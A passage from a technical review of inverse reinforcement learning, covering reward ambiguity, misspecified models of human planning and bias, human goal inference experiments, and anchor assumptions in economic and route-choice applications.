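| Demonstrator | Network that assumes optimality | Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | Learned planner, 7,000 rewards known | Learned planner, started from optimal | Learned planner, no such start | Nearly exact planner |
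|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 | 97.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 | 71.9 |

The 2.6% score comes from ambiguity between planner and reward. When the network did not start from an optimal planner, it learned a planner and a reward that fit together, but the reward was useless on its own. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner, so choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have selected the useless reward.

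The score of 8.7% has a different cause, which is that the nearly exact planner assumed the wrong model of the Boltzmann demonstrator. The demonstrator's behaviour contained enough information about the reward, since a network that assumed the right kind of noise scored 90.7%. The planner did much better on demonstrators with noiseless biases, scoring at least 87.5% for every bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works for these demonstrators because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best location still reveals that location.

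On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one. But for the optimal demonstrator, replacing the exact planner with a network reduced performance by about ten percentage points. Shah and colleagues consider this loss, which comes from approximate planning, larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

### How wrong a model can be

Nobody will have an exact model of human planning, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for an error to be harmless for each of the three standard behavioural models. A demonstrator acting on reward R may produce a policy that other rewards would produce under the assumed model. The learner may return any of these rewards, so the model is safe only if all of them are as good as R for the intended use.

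A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so it does not change which actions are best, but it does distort how strong the preferences appear. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise can also infer a reward with a correct best policy in the same environment when the demonstrator makes a different pattern of mistakes, provided that the most frequent action in each state is optimal, because the learner gives that action the highest value. But the inferred strengths can be badly wrong. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and each of two others 5% of the time, although one loses 1 unit of reward and the other loses 100. The learner will infer that both mistakes are equally bad.

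Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous because they interact with the ambiguity. In the S, X, Y example with a Boltzmann demonstrator, suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.89 when the true value is 0.9. A reward of 1 for each step in X is then worth a total of 8.09 instead of 9. A reward of 98 for taking a and −11 for each step in X fits the behaviour, since 98 − 11 × 8.09 = 9. But with the true discount factor, a is worth 98 − 99 = −1, so a policy trained on this reward takes b and fails to imitate the demonstrator even in the training environment.

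A learner's error about the dynamics can have the same effect through next-state redistribution. If an action slips 11% of the time but the learner believes it slips 10% of the time, large rewards of opposite sign for the two outcomes can average to zero in the learner's calculation but not in reality.

Both failures require large rewards that nearly cancel. If all rewards in the S, X, Y example lie between 0 and 9, the error in the discount factor can't reverse the choice, because action a remains worth at least 0.8 more than b under every reward that fits. Limiting the rewards therefore protects against small model errors as well as ambiguity.

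### Sensitivity when the reward is identifiable

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, remove the ambiguity by assuming that the correct model would identify the reward, so any error other than sampling error comes from using the wrong model. They measure the distance between the assumed and real policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities.

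Hong and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, in any task with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a squared reward error of more than half the maximum. They construct such a demonstrator by changing its action probabilities only in tiny regions around the actions in the dataset. They consider this unlikely in practice, since real biases don't depend on which actions an observer records.

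Their second theorem requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some constant c. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × the KL divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true reward fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by exactly this divergence. The learned reward fits at least as well as the true one, but no better than a perfect model. The two rewards therefore differ in fit by at most the divergence, and the curvature then limits the distance between them.

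The bound also shows how ambiguity increases the error that a wrong model can cause. If the divergence is 0.01 and c is 1, the inferred reward is within 0.14 of the true one. With the same divergence and a c of 0.01, the limit is 1.4. Under full ambiguity, the fit doesn't change between the true reward and a rival, so c is zero and the bound gives no limit.

The curvature condition can also fail without any ambiguity. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid where going up is the best action when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

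The test of this prediction used three 8-by-4 gridworlds. The agent could head for a goal worth 3 per step or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of its moves went in the wrong direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it had to find in the range from 1 to 4. One type of demonstrator underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so it took dangerous routes to the goal. Another had too low a discount factor, so it favoured the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the policy divergence, and small divergences caused only small errors. These results are reassuring about natural biases when only one reward value is unknown, but they don't cover a learner that has to infer a reward for every state and action.

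### When a bias reveals more

A simpler version of this choice separates the effect of ambiguity from that of a wrong model. Suppose moves always succeed, the waypoint is 2 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps away. The agent heads for the goal if θγ¹⁰ exceeds γ², where θ is the goal's reward per step. The true θ is 3, and the learner is given a range of 1 to 4 for it.

| Agent's discount factor | Choice | θ inferred with the correct discount factor | θ inferred assuming 0.98 |
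|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Goal | 1.18 to 4 | 1.18 to 4 |
| 0.89 | Goal | 2.54 to 4 | 1.18 to 4 |
| 0.80 | Waypoint | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1.18 |

When the learner assumes the correct discount factor, the range always contains the true value, and its width measures the ambiguity. The moderately impatient agent's behavior narrows the range most, because that agent would not walk so far for a small reward, while the most impatient agent's behavior does not narrow it at all. If the learner wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.98 for the most impatient agent, it gets the narrowest range in the table, but that range excludes the true value.

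Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects in larger simulations. They altered the equation for Q\* in eight ways, including Boltzmann noise, optimism about outcomes, misjudged control over chance, concern only for the peak reward, and three forms of short-sightedness. The first tests used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states each had one of four possible rewards, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner computed the exact posterior from trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The score was log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true reward's posterior probability, so lower is better.

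When the learner knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight biases, all except a distorted sense of gains and losses, had some setting that revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. Optimism was the most informative, followed by misjudged control and Boltzmann noise. In the best setting for misjudged control, the agent overestimated how random the outcomes of its actions were. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each bias with optimal behaviour, so the result shows only that biases can help. Many other settings made inference worse.

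A 5-by-5 gridworld with two rewards and a dangerous hole gave similar results. An optimal agent took a detour to the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one was worth 0 or 1. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1, so its behaviour differed between the two cases.

In a simulated driving task, the driver had to merge between two cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping its target speed. With no data, a uniform guess over the four weights has a log loss of 1.386. The last two columns compare the true reward weights with those estimated directly by a separate method. Cosine similarity is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, and normalised return is 1 for the best trajectory.

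| Driver's planning horizon, in steps | Log loss | Cosine similarity of weights | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver behaved similarly under all four weights, so its behavior revealed almost nothing about them. With a horizon of 3 or 5, it overtook by leaving the road when speed mattered enough. The log losses match those expected if two of the four weights led to overtaking at horizon 3 and only one did at horizon 5. The estimated weights for horizon 7 were poor even though the search started from the true weights. The resulting trajectory still earned 86% of the best return, so the inferred reward was degraded more than the policy, as in earlier experiments.

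Knowing a demonstrator's bias doesn't remove all ambiguity about the reward, because a policy has fewer free parameters than a state-action reward, no matter how the demonstrator plans. Chan and colleagues avoid this limit by allowing only a short list of possible rewards.

They also ran the learner with the wrong model, assuming Boltzmann noise with β = 10 regardless of the demonstrator's actual bias. This hurt inference much more than changing the bias did under the correct model, and the posterior was sometimes worse than the prior. An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. The learner usually did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness for a short-sighted agent.

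### An unknown planning horizon

Most IRL methods assume the demonstrator's discount factor is known. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as unknown and find that a value below the true one often gives better imitation. They tested two methods, Ng and Russell's linear program and a maximum entropy method, on four kinds of grid task, the simplest of which had 100 cells and four goals. The demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99. They scored each learned policy by the number of states in which its action differed from the demonstrator's. For both methods, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data. A good value could be found by testing 20 candidates on held-out demonstrations.

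Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A longer horizon makes more policies possible, so a learner with little data is more likely to pick a wrong one. Their proof counts the policies that some reward could make optimal, and takes this number to be one when the discount factor is zero. That is correct for a single reward, but across all state-action rewards, any policy can be optimal for a greedy agent, as the absurd pairs above show. The experiments are better evidence for the effect than the proof is.

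A discount factor that improves imitation can distort the inferred preferences. Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.5 in the S, X, Y example and that the actions in S have no reward of their own. It then infers that a step in X is worth 9 more than a step in Y, when the true difference is 1. Observing the agent after the swap shows that a and b have equal immediate rewards, but it doesn't correct this error. The difference between X and Y is then 9(1 − γ)/γ, which still depends on the unknown γ. The learner can therefore be certain that the agent prefers X to Y, but not by how much per step.

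### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often don't yet know how to get what they want when an observer starts watching them. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in such cases, using two models of the demonstrator.

A no-regret learner may make any mistakes, as long as its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. An observer can find good actions by copying whatever the learner did last in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single state, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's. But ordinary reward ambiguity remains even as the learner improves. The observer can't recover the reward, because a learner that always takes the same action may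 be indifferent between actions.

The other model is a Boltzmann learner with known β, whose estimates of the action values converge to the true ones. The observer can average the learner's choices over time and take logarithms. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of time. But with several states, this method recovers only the differences between action values within each state, so the reward remains as ambiguous as it is with an experienced Boltzmann demonstrator.

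Abdel Sadek and colleagues give proofs but no experiments. Hong and colleagues had already simulated a related case in a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner infers the location of the landing pad. They stopped the demonstrator's training early but let the learner assume the demonstrator was fully trained. The error in the inferred location again grew less than proportionally with the policy divergence. Because the learner had only a single location to infer, the experiment measures the effect of the wrong model, not of ambiguity.

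### Telling ambiguity from a wrong model

In a simulation, the most direct test is to run both the correct model and the wrong one on the same demonstrations, as Chan and colleagues did. If the learner has the full policy, the error under the correct model comes from ambiguity, and the additional error under the wrong model comes from its incorrect assumptions.

Log loss can also help detect a wrong model or prior. If both are correct, data can't make the expected log loss worse than the prior's, however ambiguous the reward is. An average log loss above that level is therefore a sign that at least one of them is wrong. A policy score has no such threshold, because ambiguity and a wrong model can each cause any amount of regret.

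When the true reward is unknown, restarting the search from different rewards is a useful test for ambiguity. The reward is ambiguous if the results differ but fit the demonstrations equally well. Results that agree can still be wrong, because an incorrect model of the demonstrator can identify a single false reward as clearly as a correct model identifies the true one.

Checking whether a single reward fits two environments becomes a weaker test as the planner becomes more flexible, and a planner that can produce any behavior will always pass. Tasks with known rewards avoid this problem, because the learner can fit the planner on some of them and check whether it infers the right reward on the others. A useless reward like the one in the experiment by Shah and colleagues would fail this check. The check is reliable only if the demonstrator plans the same way on tasks whose rewards the learner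 doesn't know.

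## Evidence from people and field data

In simulations, researchers measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one. Nobody has a record of a person's true reward, so studies of people use several substitutes for this measurement, and these test different things.

Paying or scoring participants by a known rule comes closest to a simulation. An inferred reward that contradicts the rule is suspect but not always wrong, because a participant may also dislike effort or enjoy taking risks.

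Researchers can also test predictions on choices they held back from the learner, but this can't distinguish between the rewards in the feasible set. Predicting behaviour after the task has changed is a harder test, though success is evidence only for changes of that kind. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a similar distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on routes and daily activities. In their view, only interventions or data with known preferences can show that a method recovers what people want.

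Finally, researchers can ask people directly about preferences that their behaviour leaves open, such as how the commuter feels about the view. However, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that quantities estimated from laboratory choices often correlate only weakly with questionnaires and vary from one session to the next.

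### How observers choose between goals that fit

People infer goals from behaviour every day, although many goals are usually consistent with what they see (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2007, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*). *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents experiments on how people choose among these goals. Participants watched an animated agent move through simple mazes towards marked objects. In one experiment they judged its goal while it was still moving, in another they judged its earlier goal in hindsight, and in a third they predicted what it would do next from its past behaviour.

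The researchers compared these judgements with a Bayesian model of an observer. The observer assumes that the agent receives a penalty of 1 for a straight step or a pause, √2 for a diagonal step, and none once it reaches the goal, and that it usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal from the observed path and a prior over goals.

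Such an observer can learn which of two goals is more likely even from steps that fit both equally well. Suppose object A is five cells east of the agent, and object B is five cells east and three north. A first step east is on a shortest route to both. But an agent heading for B could just as well start diagonally, so if it breaks ties at random, it goes east only half the time. With equal priors, one step east raises the probability of A to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5.

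The prior matters more when the agent does something odd. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They therefore tested models with different priors: one in which the goal never changes, one in which it can change, and one in which the agent can have subgoals. They conclude that people's judgements are approximately rational and that people are flexible about the kinds of goal they consider.

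This is evidence about how people resolve ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether they resolve it correctly, because the measure was agreement with the model. The problem was also much easier than inferring a full reward function, because the model already fixed the penalty for each step, leaving only the goal to infer.

Knowing an agent's goal helps predict its actions when the environment changes. According to research that Baker and colleagues review, infants six to twelve months old already expect an agent to keep its goal and take the most efficient new route when an obstacle moves. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe make the same kind of prediction with a formal model.

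### When people infer a reward and when they copy

An observer who has to act can also copy the demonstrator without inferring a goal. Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024), in *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, tried to distinguish the two strategies. Seventeen participants steered a robot across a 7-by-5 grid to collect a sample, using as little fuel as possible. An ordinary cell had a value of −1, other cells had values as low as −20, and reaching the target earned 100. Cells that looked the same had the same value, but participants didn't know the values. They saw five optimal routes from different starting points and then steered the robot themselves, once in the same layout and once in a new one. Each participant completed 32 trials.

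Ambiguity could cause trouble in the new layout. Suppose each ordinary cell carries a penalty of 1, and a demonstrator takes two extra moves to walk round a blue cell. The demonstrator enters three ordinary cells instead of the blue one, so the penalty for blue must be at least 3. In a new layout where the way round takes six extra moves, the detour is worthwhile only if that penalty is more than 7. The demonstration fits both a penalty of 4 and a penalty of 20, so the participant must see other routes or guess.

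Ibs and colleagues compared the participants with a maximum entropy IRL model and a model that copied actions from cells that looked similar and had similar neighbours. The participants and the IRL model both made fewer suboptimal moves than the copying model in both layouts, and the participants did about as well in the new layout as in the old one. The IRL model also predicted their routes better overall. The copying model better explained only 19 of the 224 routes in the new layouts, and 16 of those 19 came from trials with more than seven features. People may therefore turn to copying when there are too many unknown costs to work out.

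Lage and colleagues (2019) found more copying in similar tasks. Ibs and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to copy, because copying works badly in a new layout. With 17 participants and one model of each strategy, the experiment can't establish when people switch strategies, but it does show that people can transfer a reward when its form is simple. The reward depended only on a cell's appearance, so potential shaping couldn't attach a spurious bonus to an action.

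### People as demonstrators

Kim, Jeong and colleagues used an algorithm to infer the reward from people's behaviour in two tasks. In one, 52 participants guided a figure across a busy road within 30 seconds. Their score rose when they made progress or finished early, and fell when they had collisions. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and their score grew with the square of their speed.

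Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people plan over an unlimited horizon. Kim and colleagues instead train several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A router network sets each policy's weight in each state, so planning depth can vary from moment to moment.

The table shows results on maps and traffic scenarios that the learner had not seen. Accuracy is how often the participant took the action that was most probable under the model. The outcome gap is the average difference between the model's success rate and the participant's, in percentage points. Success meant crossing the road or clearing the highway.

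| Method | Accuracy, crossing | Accuracy, highway | Outcome gap, crossing | Outcome gap, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% | 28.0 | 12.3 |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% | 19.1 | 13.1 |
| Depth fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| Depth varying by state | 64.7% | 71.8% | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% | 19.0 | 14.1 |

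Variable depth clearly improves on standard adversarial IRL, although in the crossing task a single well-chosen depth gives more than half of the accuracy gain. Cloning is even more accurate, and it infers no reward. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time to a collision also reaches 79.4% accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust the inferred reward, even if the variable-depth method comes slightly closer to people's success rates.

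The better fit does not remove the shaping ambiguity either, because each policy includes an estimate of later value, which can absorb the potential at every depth. Without that estimate, a planner would ignore everything beyond its horizon, and shaping could change its choices because the potential of the last state it considers would not cancel. The method also omits the separate shaping term that Fu and colleagues had used to try to keep shaping out of the reward.

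Kim and colleagues report that the rewards from their method and from standard adversarial IRL have an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlate about as strongly. This shows that the result is fairly stable, but both methods learned from the same people with similar networks, so they could share the same error.

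More informatively, the learned reward differs from the policy. In the crossing task, the learned reward favoured moving up over doing nothing in all ten combinations of road zone and distance to the nearest car, but participants more often did nothing in six of them. This makes sense, because someone who wants to get across still waits for a car to pass. The learned reward is therefore not just the log-policy reward, but many shaped versions of it would pass the same check.

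Questionnaires gave mixed support, and only for the inferred planning depth. Participants whose depth varied more were less anxious (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the task score. With the same control, more impulsive participants increased their depth more near another vehicle on the highway (0.42). In the crossing task, this correlation was negative and not significant (−0.25). The highway measure varied a lot between training runs.

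Researchers can avoid reward ambiguity by assuming the reward and inferring something else. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, where 400 older adults described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket to collect ingredients. They assumed the same reward for everyone and estimated how consistently each person chose high-value actions, along with measures of effort such as pauses. These estimates helped identify people with cognitive impairment. But the method can't distinguish someone who is confused from someone who chooses a longer route to look at other food.

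### Anchor actions and wrong predictions

Economists who want to predict the effects of a tax or subsidy usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that any set of assumptions that determines the whole reward is equivalent to fixing the rewards of an anchor action at particular values.

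They illustrate the danger with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active costs 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10. The discount factor is 0.95. Demand can be high, medium or low. The analyst knows the firm's operating profit at each level and sees how often the firm enters and leaves, but doesn't know the entry cost, the cost of staying active or the scrap value. Data on costs and scrap values are rare, so researchers typically set one of the three to zero.

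If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, which would mean the firm is paid to enter. If the analyst sets the running cost to zero instead, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120. Both sets of estimates fit the firm's behaviour perfectly because both are shaped versions of the true reward. The first uses a potential of 10 for being in the market, which lowers the scrap value by 10 and raises the reward for entering by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, from −9 to 0.5. The second uses a potential of −110.

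The table shows the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

| Change | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Running cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Entry cost copied from a second market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| All demand levels equally likely each period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

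For the true firm, a subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% cut are the same policy. In the second model, a 10% cut shrinks an imaginary payment from 0.5 to 0.45, so it acts as a small tax. In the third, the cut amounts to a subsidy of 11.35, and the model predicts far too much entry and exit. Starting from the same state, the true gain in the firm's value is 5.5, while the second model predicts a loss of 0.3 and the third a gain of 89.8.

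### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

The 0.9 subsidy has the same predicted effect in all three models because their rewards differ only by a shaping term, and adding a known amount doesn't change that term. A percentage cut in entry costs also changes part of the shaping term, so the rewards no longer differ only by shaping.

The S, X, Y example works the same way. If a tax takes 4 from an agent for choosing a, the gap between a and b falls from 9 to 5 under both the true reward and the rival. At α = 10, both predict that the agent will choose a 62% of the time. Doubling the reward for each step in X instead raises the true probability to 86%, but the rival still predicts 71% because it gives no reward in X.

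Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for predictions to hold despite reward ambiguity, which an analyst can check from the dynamics and the planned change. Among linear changes to the reward, only three kinds leave predictions valid whatever the dynamics are: adding amounts known in advance, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same number everywhere. Predictions also hold when an action is removed, if the remaining actions work as before. They generally fail if the analyst assigns one group another group's rewards for a single action, or changes what an action leads to.

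The last row of the table shows how a correct assumption about the form of the reward can prevent a wrong prediction. The three unknown amounts don't depend on demand, and the firm can't influence demand. The potential therefore depends only on whether the firm is active, so a change in how demand moves doesn't alter the shaping term.

Predicting how much better off someone will be is harder than predicting what they will do. Reward ambiguity from shaping affects neither prediction for a known subsidy, because shaping lowers the value of each state by the same potential before and after the subsidy. If all rewards are doubled, the predicted behaviour is still unaffected, but the potential doubles too, so the estimated change in the agent's value is wrong by the original potential.

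When a prediction fails the condition, an analyst can still report the full range of outcomes that fit the data. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues developed methods for this in *Counterfactual analysis for structural dynamic discrete choice models* (2026).

### American farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied their results to farmland in 515 counties of the United States, with data mostly from 2010 to 2013. Each year, the owner of a field plants crops or leaves it for other uses, such as pasture or hay. The cost of preparing the land depends on how long the field has been without crops. Scott (2013) had earlier used "no crops" as the anchor and assumed that this choice never involves such a cost.

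The researchers estimated the model once with this anchor and once without it. In the second version, they instead treated the resale price of land as a measure of each state's value, which supplied the missing information. The table gives average costs in dollars per acre, followed by two predictions.

| | With the anchor | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Planting crops again the next year | 722 | 1,229 |
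| Planting after one year without crops | 2,584 | 1,119 |
| Planting after two or more years | 5,071 | 4,530 |
| Choosing no crops after a year of crops | 0 (assumed) | 2,380 |
| Long-run elasticity of cropland to crop returns | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Change in cropland under a fertiliser tax | 0.32 | −0.16 |

The researchers used the land prices to reject the assumption of zero costs. Yet both versions have the same elasticity, so in each a 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7%. The elasticities had to match because crop returns belong to the part of the reward that the data determine, so the rise adds a known amount to the reward.

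The fertiliser tax is different. A year without crops lets the soil recover, so the owner needs less fertiliser afterwards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues represent the tax as an increase in the cost of replanting without a year's rest, equal to a tenth of the benefit of that rest. In the model that uses land prices, this benefit is about $110 per acre, so the tax is $11. In the anchored model, rest appears to make planting $1,862 more expensive, so the tax becomes a subsidy of $186. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, but the reported results fit this version.) The anchored model predicts more cropland, which the researchers read as a 32% increase, and the land-price model predicts less.

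The disagreement shows that a wrong anchor can reverse a prediction in real data. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a fertiliser tax. In the version with land prices, the 95% interval for planting after one year without crops runs from $284 to $4,020, so a benefit of $110 is very uncertain. That version also assumes that a field's price equals its value to the owner.

In some settings, one action is a more natural choice for having its reward fixed. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers can always stop, so the study sets the reward for stopping to zero. This is reasonable if stopping is equally attractive at every point. But if readers sometimes stop because they have better things to do that evening, the model will underestimate the reward of reading the next chapter.

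### Constraints that look like preferences

The largest field applications predict routes. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out journeys by taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips there and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Reward ambiguity does little harm in these applications because the routes are for the current road network.

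Reward ambiguity does more harm when a city wants to predict how people will respond to a toll. Tran, Bui and Mai give the example of a parent who has to take a child to school before a deadline and then get to work. If the parent avoids a toll road, the toll may be too expensive. But the parent may also need a different route to reach the school on time, have no car that day, or not know about the road. Congestion may have slowed the road, or the location data may have a gap. A flexible reward function can represent any of these explanations as a dislike of the road.

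The same happens with daily activities. A person who stays at home may prefer to be there, or may have to look after children or have no transport. The data look the same in each case, but a new bus line would lead only the person without transport to go out more. The mistake comes from assuming the wrong set of available actions, not from potential shaping, so even a method that identifies the reward perfectly for that set will return a false preference.

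Tran and colleagues recommend building constraints into the environment so that the learned reward doesn't have to account for them. A closed road or a missing car should remove an action, and a school deadline should limit the schedule. This requires information that location records seldom contain, such as whether a household owns a car. They find that the models in mobility studies predict well, but that the studies still offer little evidence from interventions or from transfer between road networks. Studies of daily schedules, in particular, have not yet shown that their learned rewards would stay the same after a major change in housing or transport.
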